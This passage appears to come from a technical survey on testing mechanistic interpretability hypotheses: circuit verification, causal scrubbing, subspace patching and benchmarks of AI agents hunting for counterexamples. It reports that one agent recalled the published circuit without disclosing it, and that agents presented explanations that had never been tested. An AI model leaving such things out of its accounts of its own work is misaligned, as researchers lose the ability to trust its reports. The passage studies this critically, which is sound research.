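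The method also applies to the values that an experimenter substitutes for components outside the circuit. When those values could vary over the range the verifier covered, circuits built with zeros or average activations stayed within the tolerance only 33% to 63% of the time, while the verified circuits again always did. A circuit can therefore look faithful on an input because of the ablation values chosen, even if the search has covered every input of interest.

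Ladner and Althoff apply verification to language models one layer at a time. They define δ* as the largest difference between a part of the model and its replacement network anywhere in a region. Any difference that an attack finds is a lower bound on δ*, and a verifier provides an upper bound. If a directed search finds no larger difference, δ* could still lie anywhere between the two bounds.

For GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, the verifier proved an upper bound below 1 at layer 1, but both the upper and lower bounds rose in later layers. The attacks also found larger differences in those layers, so the increase was not due only to a weakness of the verifier. Retraining the layer 6 autoencoder to make it easier to verify lowered the upper bound by about 90%. Even then, of the 20 most active features, there were only two or three that the verifier could guarantee would remain active under the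 attacks.

At each layer, the region contains the activations from altered versions of a sentence and every point between them. Some of those points may be activations that no sentence produces, and a failure there would not refute a hypothesis restricted to real text. Other paraphrases may produce activations outside the region, where the guarantee does not apply. To verify the whole model, the possible outputs of each layer would have to fit inside the region covered at the next layer. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the region was still about five times too small.

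### Certified circuits

The guarantee in *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) concerns the data used to discover a circuit. If adding, removing or replacing a few examples changes which components the algorithm selects, the circuit may reflect accidents of the sample. The method repeatedly deletes a random part of the data and runs the discovery algorithm on the rest. It keeps a component only if the algorithm selects it in a large enough share of the runs.

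Let p be the probability of deleting each example and τ the required share. If someone edits r examples, a random subsample omits all of them with probability p^r, and the edit then has no effect on the result. The share of runs that select a component can therefore fall by at most 1 − p^r. A component that starts above τ keeps a majority as long as τ − (1 − p^r) is at least one half, which gives

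r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋.

With their usual settings for images, p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, r is 1. Larger data sets let them reach values of r up to 59. They estimate the shares from 1,000 random deletions, and the guarantees hold with 99.9% confidence.

The theorem is slightly stronger than this argument supports. According to it, the decision on a component cannot change after r edits. But suppose an algorithm always selects a neuron unless one particular image is present, and someone replaces another image with that one. The share of runs that select the neuron falls from 1 to 0.6, which is below the 0.95 threshold, so the method would no longer certify it. The formula guarantees only that most runs would still select the neuron.

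Certified circuits often do well in practice. For the IOI task, Anani and colleagues found a certified circuit that matched the accuracy of an uncertified one with 58% fewer connections. But a circuit can be discovered stably and still disagree with the model on new inputs. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong, the full network classified 7% correctly, while the certified circuits classified 94% correctly. The circuits therefore disagreed with the network on at least 87% of the photographs.

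Each of those circuits represents one class, and the experimenters tested it only on images of that class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would score 100%. Such a circuit may help locate the parts of a network that respond to crocodiles, but as a description of how the network classifies these photographs, it has many counterexamples that certification does not rule out.

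### Why complete coverage does not settle the mechanism

A hypothesis that correctly predicts a network's output on every input may still be wrong about how the network computes it. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂. It combines the outputs of six components by exclusive or (XOR), which returns 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. One component outputs x₂, two output x₁, two output x₁ XOR x₂, and the last always outputs 0. The duplicates cancel, so the network always outputs x₂.

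A circuit containing only the first component returns x₂. Another circuit, containing one of the components that output x₁ and one that outputs x₁ XOR x₂, also returns x₂ because the two copies of x₁ cancel. Both circuits match the network on all four possible inputs, so an exhaustive search finds no counterexample to either. A preference for smaller circuits would favour the first, but flipping the output of any one of the six components changes the full network's answer.

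Rival mechanisms that produce the same outputs differ only inside the network, so the search has to cover interventions as well as inputs. For addition modulo 113, replacing one component's output on each input with its output on every other input requires about 163 million pairs of clean and corrupted inputs. A computer could run these, but the number of sets of components doubles with each component added to the network, and an experimenter can also replace an activation with values that no input produces. Checking all 12,769 inputs therefore covers only a small part of the tests that could refute a hypothesis about the mechanism.

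## Errors that the test cannot expose

A search can reach a case where H is false and still fail to reveal the error, because nothing visibly goes wrong there. Any test that checks only outputs has this problem with the two XOR circuits, so experimenters also intervene on a network's internals. But an intervention can also miss an error, and it can cause a failure that is not due to an error in H.

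### How causal scrubbing works

In 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published causal scrubbing, a general method for testing mechanistic hypotheses by resample ablation. The experimenter draws the hypothesis as a graph and matches each node to a part of the network. Each node computes something from the nodes that feed into it. The hypothesis then implies that some activations are interchangeable. For example, if a part computes only whether the input is greater than 3, its activation on 5 should work just as well when the input is 8.

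The algorithm takes an ordinary input and works backwards from the output. For each part that the hypothesis includes, it draws a random input that gives that part the same value under the hypothesis. It then draws new inputs in the same way for the parts that feed into this one, so the final run combines pieces of many inputs. For parts that are irrelevant under the hypothesis, it can draw any input. If the hypothesis is true, the network should do the task about as well after these substitutions as before.

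Suppose a small network adds four digits a, b, c and d by computing a + b, then adding c, then d. On the input 3, 5, 2, 7, the first sum is 8 and the output is 17. Under the true hypothesis, replacing that first sum with the one from the input 1, 7, 4, 9 should not change the output, because 1 + 7 is also 8, and the output does stay at 17. Under a false hypothesis, that the network adds a and c first, using the first sum from 4, 9, 1, 6 should not change the output either, because 4 + 1 equals 3 + 2. But the network's first sum on that input is 13, so the output changes to 22 and exposes the error.

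The usual score is the percentage of loss recovered,

100% × (E_scrubbed − E_random) / (E_model − E_random).

E_model is the network's average loss, or error on the task, E_scrubbed is its average loss after the substitutions, and E_random is its average loss when the experimenter shuffles the right answers among the inputs. A score near 100% counts in favour of the hypothesis. Redwood's researchers preferred to compare averages because part of a network's behaviour may be noise, and a hypothesis that had to match the whole pattern of outputs would also have to explain the noise.

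### Explanations with the same function

Researchers tested causal scrubbing on small hand-built graphs whose true mechanism they knew. It usually gave worse scores to worse hypotheses, but it also accepted some false ones, including hypotheses that describe a part's output correctly but not how the part computes it.

Suppose part of a network sorts lists by quicksort, which splits a list around a chosen value, but according to H it uses merge sort, which sorts each half and then merges them. If H's graph has a single node for the sorting, the inputs 3, 1, 2 and 2, 3, 1 are interchangeable at that node, because both become 1, 2, 3. They are also interchangeable under the true description, so no swap allowed under H can change the output. A perfect score is therefore equally likely under either algorithm, which means a Bayes factor of 1.

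H becomes easier to test if its graph includes more intermediate steps, because they permit more swaps and so more tests that H could fail. For example, if under H one part of the network held the sorted first half of the list, the experimenter could replace that part's activation with the one from a list that has the same first half and a different second half. A network that sorted in another way would probably produce a wrong list.

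### False explanations whose errors cancel

Causal scrubbing can also accept a hypothesis that is wrong about which function the network computes. Suppose a network should compute the XOR of two bits but returns the first bit, and H is the hypothesis that it returns the second. The algorithm may then replace the first bit with a random one, because that bit is irrelevant under H.

| Input | Right answer | Network's output | Output according to H | Normal error | Average error after scrubbing |
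|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

H and the network disagree on two of the four inputs, so a search that tries all four is certain to reach the error. But the average loss is 0.5 before and after scrubbing, because the substitutions make the network worse on two inputs and better on the other two. (The percentage of loss recovered is undefined here. Shuffled answers also have a loss of 0.5, so the formula divides zero by zero.)

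The same thing can happen to a network that does much better than chance. Suppose a network should add three digits and a final number that is either 1 or −1, but its answer is always 2 too high. According to H, the network ignores the final number. Half the time, scrubbing leaves that number unchanged and the error stays at 2. A quarter of the time, it changes 1 to −1 and the error falls to 0. In the remaining quarter, it changes −1 to 1 and the error rises to 4. The average error is still 2, so H scores 100%.

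A different measure of loss would have helped only a little. The average squared error rises from 4 to 6, but shuffled answers have a squared error above 50, so the percentage recovered is still about 96%.

Errors can cancel in this way only if the network makes mistakes, since no substitution can improve on a loss of zero. An experimenter can avoid the problem by comparing the network's outputs on each input before and after scrubbing. With this comparison, an experimenter would see the output change half the time in the XOR example.

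### When several explanations pass every test

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, trace many false discoveries to non-identifiability, which means that the available observations do not single out one explanation. They treat an explanation e as a simplified model that answers causal queries about a network, such as what it would output if one head's activation came from another prompt. The expected error of e is

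L(e) = E[D(q(C), S_e(q))],

where the average is over the queries q that the experimenter might ask. Here q(C) is the network's answer, S_e(q) is the explanation's answer, and D measures the difference. The task is identifiable if exactly one candidate explanation has the lowest expected error.

Two explanations that both have an expected error of zero agree on practically every query the search could draw, so a longer search of the same kind won't separate them. If they have the same positive error, they may still disagree on particular queries, so an experimenter can learn something by looking at the answers one at a time.

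Redundancy in the network is a common cause of non-identifiability. If either of two pathways is sufficient for a task, a circuit that contains only one of them reproduces the behaviour. An agent that tests only for sufficiency will never refute the claim that the network depends on the pathway it chose. To refute that claim, the agent has to disable the pathway, as Wang and colleagues did with the name mover heads. Méloux and colleagues therefore recommend a wider range of queries, though they warn that this requires more data.

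### Random networks as controls

The salmon in the title comes from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. Parts of its brain seemed to respond, because the analysis tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests.

Méloux and colleagues collect similar results from neural networks with random weights, including the saliency maps described earlier. Sparse autoencoders extract apparently interpretable features from random transformers. Exhaustive studies of small networks find several incompatible explanations even when the weights are random. Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that existing methods of causal abstraction, which match parts of a network to the variables of a simpler algorithm, can in general produce explanations for random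 networks too.

One demonstration uses probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. Researchers randomised the weights of BERT, a language model released by Google in 2018, and a probe could still predict better than chance whether a film review was favourable. Random weights pass on some information about which words a review contains, so the probe's result accurately reflected the activations, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network had learned to represent sentiment.

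As a remedy, they propose applying the same method to B randomised copies of the network. If T_obs measures how well the explanation fits the trained network, and T_b how well the corresponding explanation fits copy b, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies with T_b ≥ T_obs) / (B + 1).

One study compared probes on a trained BERT with probes on 20 randomised copies of it. Sentiment probes on the trained model beat random guessing at every layer, but their results did not differ significantly from those on the randomised copies at any layer. Results for part-of-speech probes differed significantly only in the middle layers.

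Twenty copies are too few for firm conclusions. The smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a layer can pass at the usual 5% threshold only by beating every copy. No layer could pass after a standard correction for testing 12 layers, the kind of correction the salmon experiment was meant to encourage. Running more copies would solve this.

To apply the same control to an agent that searches for counterexamples, an experimenter can have it explain a randomised network and then try to refute its own explanation. If it finds no counterexample there either, its failure to find one in the trained network is no evidence that training produced the mechanism. Méloux and colleagues call this control a very low bar and want tests against rival hypotheses that describe meaningful computations. For example, if other heads do the copying, H is false, but the trained network could still differ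 greatly from a random one.

### Mechanistic unit tests and known circuits

The usual evidence for a circuit is that intervening on it changes the target behaviour, but a crude intervention that damages many things at once would also change it. *When Circuits Are Too Broad* therefore proposes four controls, called mechanistic unit tests. The table applies them to the claim that the name mover heads copy the indirect object.

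| Check | What the experimenter could do | Result that counts against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Nuisance rewrites | Change irrelevant wording, such as the place | Disabling the heads no longer has the effect |
| Matched negatives | Use similar sentences that require no copying | Disabling the heads has the same effect |
| Off-target damage | Disable the heads on unrelated text | Predictions there become much worse |
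| Cheap baselines | Disable as many heads chosen at random | Performance on the task falls just as much |

The protocol also plots the effect on the target against off-target damage as the intervention gets stronger. In a controlled case study and a small pilot on distilgpt2, a compressed version of GPT-2, the usual test, which looks only at the target behaviour, missed failures involving particular words and negation. The pilot is too small to show how common such failures are.

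The check for off-target damage is especially relevant to circuits made of whole components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that such circuits are consistent across examples of one task but overlap heavily across unrelated tasks, largely because they contain the same MLPs. So if disabling these MLPs ruins performance on a task, we learn little about how the model does that task in particular. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to a task but varied from one example to another.

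Controls are more informative when the experimenter knows the true mechanism. *InterpBench* (2024) argues that a protocol for checking circuits is valid only if it distinguishes true circuits from false ones in practice, and it provides transformers whose circuits are known so that protocols can be tested this way. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) tested whether six published circuits preserve the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in them, and whether they contain unnecessary parts. Hard-coded circuits came close to the ideal, while circuits discovered in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees. The result for hard-coded circuits suggests that the tests rarely reject a true hypothesis. To estimate how often the tests reject a false one, an experimenter would have to run them on circuits known to be false.

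A published failure can help when no known circuit is available. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) proposes groups of heads that are active together and tests each group by disabling it. Disabling one group in the OLMoE model had an effect 5.6 standard deviations away from that of disabling random heads, but in the wrong direction. The paper argues that four successes and one clear failure are better evidence for a method than five successes. This is reasonable, because the failure shows that the test can reject a proposal that had looked promising. But it is weaker evidence of the test's power than catching a planted error would be, because nobody knew beforehand that the proposal was false.

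### When the score prefers the worse circuit

A search that compares the right hypotheses can still choose the wrong one if its score is misleading. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, 2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits for the same task. They scored each circuit's faithfulness by the KL divergence between its predictions and the model's on one set of prompts, then measured its behaviour on new prompts, usually as the share of answers on which circuit and model agreed. They call a pair misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score does worse on the new prompts.

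Each altered circuit is a published circuit with some of its components, from just one up to 75% of them, replaced by components from outside it. The table shows how often misrankings were found among these altered circuits. In the acronym task, the model predicts a letter of an acronym.

| What replaces signals from outside the circuit | IOI | Greater-than | Docstring | Acronym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
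| Activations from another prompt | 6.1% | 4.4% | 5.6% | 7.8% |
| Average activations | 24.7% | 6.2% | 12.7% | 20.2% |
| Zeros | 19.5% | 53.4% | 18.6% | 33.8% |

When zeros replaced the original activations, the score picked the better of two circuits slightly less often than chance on the greater-than task, and the circuits it wrongly ranked higher were on average 26 percentage points worse. Using activations from other prompts as replacements gave far better results. But when Geng and colleagues used these replacements to compare circuits found by four automated methods on these tasks, the score still misranked 13% to 24% of the pairs, depending on the method. Most of these mistakes were small, with an average loss of only one or two percentage points.

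They attribute the misrankings to context distortion. Replacing signals from outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it, so a circuit can score well because it happens to tolerate the replacements. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the model's own signals. For 96 of the pairs, they found a set of signals that, when restored, corrected the ranking on both the original prompts and new ones.

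This result supports the explanation less strongly than the figure suggests. The experiment used up to 50 sets of signals for each pair, and if the ranking of two similar circuits flips easily, some set will probably correct it. Applying the same treatment to correctly ranked pairs would show how often it makes a right ranking wrong. The measure of behaviour also replaces the signals outside the circuit with activations from other prompts, so it does not show directly which circuit the intact model uses. The experiment does show that the choice of replacement can decide which of two hypotheses seems better.

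### When the test is at fault

Context distortion can also make a true hypothesis look false if the replaced signals disrupt a circuit that works properly in the intact model. The French physicist Pierre Duhem described the general problem in 1906. A prediction follows only from a hypothesis together with auxiliary assumptions. In a patching experiment, we assume, among other things, that the code alters the right layer, that the metric measures the intended behaviour, and that the patch doesn't push the network into a state where it works differently. If the prediction fails, we can conclude only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false.

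Nineteenth-century astronomers met this problem twice. Their predictions of Uranus's orbit from Newton's theory failed because they had wrongly assumed that no unknown planet was disturbing it, and they soon found Neptune. When their predictions for Mercury also failed, some proposed another unseen planet, but nobody found one, and the error was in Newton's theory itself.

The strength of an apparent counterexample depends on how probable the assumptions behind the prediction are. Suppose H has a probability of 0.8, independent of the assumptions. The prediction always succeeds if H and the assumptions are all true, and fails half the time otherwise. If the assumptions have a probability of 0.9, a failed prediction lowers the probability of H to 0.29. If they have a probability of 0.6, it lowers the probability of H only to 0.62, and that of the assumptions to 0.23. The false-alarm rate,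 which is the probability that the prediction fails when H is true, is 0.05 in the first case and 0.2 in the second.

### The dispute over subspace patching

A disagreement about the IOI circuit shows how hard it can be to tell whether H or the test is at fault. It concerns subspace patching, in which the experimenter replaces the activation along one or a few directions and leaves the rest unchanged. For a single direction v of length 1, a patch from a source prompt s into a target prompt t changes the activation a_t to

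a_t + (v·a_s − v·a_t) v.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), developed by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, trains the direction v until the patch has the desired effect on the model's output.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda warned in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that such a patch can work for the wrong reason. In their toy network, an input x produces three hidden values, (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second value plus the third, so it equals x. The third value carries the signal. The first is disconnected, meaning it has no effect on the output, and the second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but never varies.

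Suppose we patch from the input 5 into the input 1 along the direction halfway between the first two values, (1, 1, 0)/√2. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network now behaves as if its input were 5, although neither of the patched values carries the signal in normal operation. This happens because the disconnected value differs between the two inputs, and the patch adds half of that difference to the dormant value, which activates it.

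They then found a similar direction in GPT-2 small, in the layer 8 MLP. This MLP lies between the S-inhibition heads, which send the position signal, and the name mover heads, which receive it. Wang and colleagues had found that it made no significant contribution. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference and how often it made the model choose the wrong name.

| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
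|---|---|---|
| The whole layer 8 MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

An agent that obtained the second row could report it as a counterexample to the claim that the MLP does not carry the position signal. Makelov and colleagues think that report would be mistaken. Patching the whole MLP slightly increases the model's preference for the right name. The MLP's output weights turn 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation are disconnected from its output, and the effect of the single direction mostly disappears when its disconnected part is removed. The direction in the residual stream passes the same check easily.

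Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion". In their view, a patch that changes only 4% of answers has failed to find any relevant structure. They add that the logit difference can mislead, since it falls by half if the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. But this example is far from typical of the IOI task, where the average logit difference is about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 in favour of the right name. A fall of 46.7% would reduce those odds to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues note that three components with such an effect would be enough to change the answer.

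Wu and colleagues also argue that the check for disconnected parts rejects good explanations. They apply it to the third hidden value of the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. In their calculation, removing the disconnected part changes the output of a patch from 5 into 1 from 5 to 1.8. But the patching formula requires a direction of length 1, and they use a shorter one. Rescaling it to length 1 restores the output to 5, although they claim that rescaling would make the loss of effect larger.

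However, the rescaled check is no better in this network, because the illusory direction passes it too. The network has only one output, so the connected part of every direction points the same way. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the check can fail, even though their calculation doesn't show it. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction between faithful and illusory directions artificial in the toy network, where rotating the hidden values would swap the roles of the two directions. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream.

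The deeper disagreement is over what the patch was meant to test. Wu and colleagues regard the effect as a fact about the network's geometry that interpretability methods should be able to discover. The effect is real, and it refutes the claim that no change inside the layer 8 MLP could shift the model towards the wrong name. But a hypothesis about the model's mechanism depends on a different claim, that the MLP plays no part in carrying the position signal on ordinary sentences, and the effect doesn't refute that. The two groups' results agree on this point. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, patching the MLP's output changed no answers, while patching the residual stream after layer 8 changed about 70%.

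A second experiment, on factual recall, has a different weakness. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that training may have produced a patch that only returns the other fact's answer. An agent that finds a counterexample by training a direction should therefore test it on prompts not used in training. The experiment does help explain why editing a layer's weights can change a fact that the layer doesn't store. Patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a simple edit of the weights, so such an edit could also work by activating a dormant pathway.

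Researchers have continued to use subspace patching, with precautions. For example, *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) defends its patches on the grounds that it selects subspaces because they are nearly independent of one another, not because they have a large effect. It also patches the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend, and inspects the subspaces it finds.

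The toy network shows why independence helps. Its first and third hidden values are always equal, so patching either one alone produces a state that no input produces. The direction (1, 0, 1)/√2 contains all the variation in the hidden values, so what remains is constant. Patching along this direction from input 5 into input 1 gives (5, 0, 5), the state that input 5 produces. If a prediction failed after such a patch, it would be hard to attribute the failure to an abnormal state.

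## How good AI agents are at finding counterexamples

An AI agent that tests a mechanistic hypothesis has to choose an intervention, write the code for it and interpret the result. A mistake at any of these steps can leave a false hypothesis unrefuted. Researchers have mostly measured how well agents explain circuits and how often they find bugs in programs. Those results give a rough idea of search power. Experimenters who need a number can plant errors and count how many the agent finds.

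### Circuits with known mechanisms

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested an agent called HyVE on 84 small transformers from the InterpBench collection. Each began as a short program, such as one that returns the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". A compiler turned the program into a transformer, and further training made its weights more like those of an ordinary network while keeping each step of the program in a known component. The transformers have 163 such components in total, and Khan and colleagues wrote a reference description of each.

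HyVE (June 2026) studies one component at a time. It inspects the component's activations, proposes a hypothesis about what the component does, then plans and runs an intervention to test the hypothesis. If the result refutes the hypothesis, HyVE proposes another, up to a limit of three. Khan and colleagues ran it with four language models.

| Model running HyVE | Soundness of test plans (0 to 2) | Code runs without an error | Quality of role descriptions (0 to 1) | Tasks identified |
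|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.71 | 52% | 0.46 | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.41 | 80% | 0.59 | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.24 | 93% | 0.58 | 75% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.71 | 62% | 0.25 | 25% |

A plan scores 2 for soundness if it directly tests the hypothesis's key prediction, 1 if it tests the hypothesis indirectly or incompletely, and 0 if it doesn't test it at all. Two people rated the plans for only 17 components, and they agreed weakly (a kappa of 0.37, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). So the order of Gemini and Claude in that column is uncertain, though the gap between GPT-5.4 and Qwen is probably real.

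No model was good at both planning tests and running them. GPT-5.4 wrote the soundest plans, but nearly half of its code runs failed, often because of mismatched array shapes or misused library functions. Dividing the soundness score by 2 and multiplying it by the share of successful runs gives 0.44 for GPT-5.4, 0.56 for Gemini, 0.58 for Claude and 0.22 for Qwen. These numbers are close to the quality scores of the final descriptions. With only four models, the match could be partly a coincidence, and a soundness score is not a probability, but we would expect such a match if a useful test needs both a sound plan and working code.

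When HyVE runs out of attempts on a component, it keeps its latest hypothesis as a tentative explanation, so the final account can include hypotheses that never passed a test. Readers need to know which ones those are.

### Tests that could not have refuted the claim

A hypothesis can also pass a test that could not have exposed its error. In the transformer that computes the fraction of "x" tokens, an MLP in the first layer marks each "x", and an attention head in the second layer averages the marks by attending equally to every position so far. In one description, the agent correctly identified the average but wrongly said that the head attends more to positions with an "x".

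In a test plan for the same head, the agent proposed replacing the head's output with an average activation and measuring how the model's answers changed. This is a reasonable test of whether the head contributes to the fraction. But the answers would get worse whether the head attends equally to all positions or prefers those with an "x", because the model depends on the head either way, so the test's Bayes factor for the claim that the head prefers "x" is 1. The agent could have tested that claim by looking at the attention weights for the sequence "c, x, a", since equal weights would have refuted it.

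Khan and colleagues also ran HyVE without the validation step, so that the initial hypothesis went into the final account untested. Description quality fell from 0.58 to 0.51 for Claude and from 0.59 to 0.53 for Gemini, but by only 0.01 for each of the other two models. Claude's untested hypotheses fell 0.49 short of a perfect score, and testing recovered a seventh of that shortfall. This suggests that many mistakes in the first hypotheses survived testing or were replaced by other mistakes. It is not an estimate of search power, because catching a wrong hypothesis doesn't raise the score if the next one is equally wrong.

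A less structured agent often ran no relevant test. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. It performed a causal intervention in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in four it inferred the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network. Yet it identified the task in 77% of cases, the same rate as HyVE on those circuits. So a correct answer doesn't show that an agent has tested its explanation.

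Suppose an intervention exposes a false claim with probability 0.8, and observation alone never does. An agent that intervenes in 15 of 31 cases has an average power of 0.39, so its verdict of "supported" has a Bayes factor of 1.6. A reader who checks the agent's log can instead use a Bayes factor of 5 for the cases in which the agent intervened and 1 for the rest.

### A circuit in an ordinary language model

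Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on ten components of Llama 3 8B, a language model that Meta released in 2024. The components belong to a circuit that adds three numbers. Some carry one of the numbers to the end of the prompt, some act as backups, and some only look important. The outputs of this last group favor the right answer on the logit lens, a method that converts a component's output directly into scores for the next token, but the model answers just as well without them.

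Human raters judged eight of the ten descriptions correct when HyVE ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, six when it ran on GPT-5.4, and only one when it ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini had written the best descriptions of the small transformers, by a narrow margin, but on Llama it often treated a strong logit-lens signal as proof that a component mattered. Ten components is a small sample, but the reversal is large enough to raise doubt about whether success on small transformers predicts success on ordinary models.

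The Llama study also contains a good example of an agent refuting its own hypothesis. Using Claude, HyVE first proposed that head 1 in layer 16 is a main carrier of the third number. This implied that disabling the head would lower accuracy considerably, but accuracy did not fall. HyVE then proposed that the head is a backup, and disabled it together with two stronger heads that carry the same number. This time accuracy fell further than when it disabled only the two stronger heads. Khan and colleagues had found the same effect in their own experiments, where disabling the head after the other two lowered accuracy from 41% to 12%.

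### Agents that remember the published answer

Researchers usually don't know the true mechanism of a circuit in an ordinary model, so they compare an agent's explanation with a published one. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues did this for six circuits, including the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (March 2026). Their agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1 and could inspect attention, apply the logit lens and patch activations. It made 14 tool calls per component on average, over four or five rounds of experiments.

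The agent was compared with a one-shot baseline, in which the same model received a fixed set of results and wrote its explanation in a single pass. A second model, GPT-5, matched both sets of explanations to the published ones. The agent did about as well as the baseline, even though it could design its own experiments. Many of these experiments were sensible, such as testing whether a name mover head also works in sentences about a company sending a proposal to a client. But either the extra experiments seldom improved the explanation, or the comparison with published explanations could not detect the improvement.

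One reason is that the model could already recall some of the answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the IOI circuit without letting it run any experiments, it correctly listed all the name mover and S-inhibition heads by layer and number. During the experiments, it never wrote that it recognised the task. For less famous circuits, it could often guess an algorithm close to the published one from the form of the prompts. Khan and colleagues had left the two IOI transformers out of their benchmark to avoid this problem.

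Haklay and colleagues then tried to find out whether the agent was using its experiments or its memory. They mixed each experimental result with a scrambled version of itself,

(1 − α) × original result + α × scrambled result,

where α here is the share of noise and not the false-alarm rate. Performance on the IOI circuit barely changed at moderate noise levels and fell substantially when α exceeded 0.7. Memory alone therefore cannot explain the agent's success. But the stable performance at lower levels has two possible explanations. The agent may have recovered the pattern despite the noise, or it may have filled the gaps from memory.

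An agent that remembers the published answer is poor at finding counterexamples to it. It can mistake an ambiguous result for the expected one, and blame an unexpected result on its own code. It is also likely to choose tests that resemble the published ones, which the hypothesis has already passed. Suppose that in 60% of runs the agent effectively repeats the published account, and in the other 40% it searches with a power of 0.8. The overall power is 0.32, so finding no counterexample favors the hypothesis by a Bayes factor of about 1.5. Running a second agent that learned from the same papers adds little, because it tends to miss the same counterexamples.

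### A successful challenge to a published label

An agent's results can nevertheless show that a human label is doubtful. In 2024, researchers described head 6 in layer 2 of Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, which attends to the token just before the current one. Haklay and colleagues' agent ran experiments that did not show this pattern consistently. Haklay and colleagues then tested the head on 150 examples from the Pile, a large collection of text, and the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them.

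With 150 examples, the margin of error is about eight percentage points, so the true share on such text probably lies between 34% and 50%. This refutes the claim that the head always attends most to the previous token, and counts against the claim that it usually does. The agent had also found the pattern inconsistent in its own experiments on the IOI task, which weakens the defence that the label concerned IOI sentences and not general text.

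According to the published account of another of the six circuits, 40 heads fetch the right object from a list of boxes and their contents. Haklay and colleagues tested these heads on 500 examples after noticing that the agent's and the baseline's explanations conflicted with that account. Several heads did not clearly behave as described.

In both cases, the system had to explain the component without being told its published role, and the researchers found the disagreement by comparing its explanation with that role. This suggests that asking an agent to describe a component without showing it the hypothesis is a better way to use it as a critic than showing it the hypothesis and asking for counterexamples. The experimenter can then test any point on which the agent's description differs from the hypothesis. This works best on circuits that the agent has not read about.

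### Finding bugs in programs

Finding an input that breaks a program is a similar task, and researchers can score it automatically. The hypothesis is that the program solves a stated problem, and a counterexample is a permitted input on which it gives the wrong output. For *Can Language Models Falsify?*, Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025) built the REFUTE benchmark from 324 incorrect programs that people had submitted to programming contests. They removed programs that random inputs could easily break, and favoured ones that had passed the organisers' tests before another contestant broke them.

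In February 2025, the best model, OpenAI's o3-mini (high), found a counterexample for about 9% of the incorrect programs it was given. Judging by its contest rating, it could solve about 48% of the same problems itself. Showing it a correct solution raised its success rate only from 8.6% to 9.3%, so the difficulty lay at least partly in working out where the incorrect program would differ from a correct one.

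The search strategy also mattered. Sinha and colleagues told the models to write a slow but simple solution and a random input generator, then look for inputs on which the simple solution and the program being tested gave different outputs. With this strategy, o3-mini found counterexamples for 6% of the programs that it had failed to break with any other strategy. But across models, 35% of attempts ended with an incorrect counterexample, usually because the model's simple solution was wrong. An agent that tests circuits could make a similar mistake by deriving the wrong prediction from the hypothesis. Someone should therefore rerun every reported counterexample and check both the prediction and the measurement.

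Success rates have since risen a great deal. *CodeHacker* (2026) reports that the ability to break programs distinguishes stronger reasoning models from weaker ones. In October 2026, Deng, Li and colleagues published results for newer models in *Beyond the Verdict*. They used incorrect programs from UOJ, an online judging site, and from the 2026 contests of the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO). The hard UOJ programs had passed the site's standard tests before a user broke them. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.8, which had one attempt at each program and no tools.

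| Incorrect programs | Number | Share that Claude Opus 4.8 broke | Bayes factor if it fails to break one |
|---|---|---|---|
| UOJ, easy | 479 | 77% | 4.4 |
| UOJ, hard | 1,046 | 67% | 3.0 |
| USACO, easy | 180 | 94% | 18 |
| USACO, hard | 420 | 88% | 8.1 |

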